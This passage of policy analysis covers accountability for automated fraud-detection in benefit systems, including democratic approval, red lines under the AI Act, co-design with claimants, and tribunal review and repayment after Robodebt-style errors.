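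Democratic approval may not protect the people a system harms. Most voters do not claim benefits, so they share the savings from a fraud-detection system while a few claimants bear its errors. A majority could knowingly accept 70 wrongful suspensions a month. Green's red lines should rule out the worst systems before any vote, but somebody has to draw them. When 62 civil society organisations asked for red lines in the AI Act, the European Commission's draft still allowed most of the uses they had highlighted, classifying them only as high-risk. Courts therefore need the power to strike down a system even after the public has approved it.

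Giving claimants a larger part in the decision might also help. Carney doubts that "co-design", in which officials develop a system with its users, achieves this in government, because officials usually consult people about a system they have already chosen. Co-design protects people only if they can help decide whether a system is needed, what form it takes and how it changes later. In the benefits case, the office would have to ask claimants before it bought the fraud system, when they could still suggest writing to people to ask for a payslip instead.

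### Remedies for the remaining errors

Green's proposal focuses on the decision to adopt a system and does little for the 35 people a month who lose payments even after the office repairs the data match. The Royal Commission asked for both individual review and an auditing body, and the two can support each other. For example, Australia's new Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a systemic problem it finds in one person's case to the head of the department. Carney considers such powers promising but untested.

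They depend on cases reaching the tribunal. If wrongly suspended claimants in the benefits case reached it as rarely as people with Robodebt debts did, one case in 2,000, the tribunal would see fewer than one every two years, even at the original rate of 70 wrongful suspensions a month. The office therefore has to look for errors without waiting for complaints, and repay everyone affected. If it discovered the faulty match only after a year, it would owe money to 420 people, most of whom might never have asked for it.
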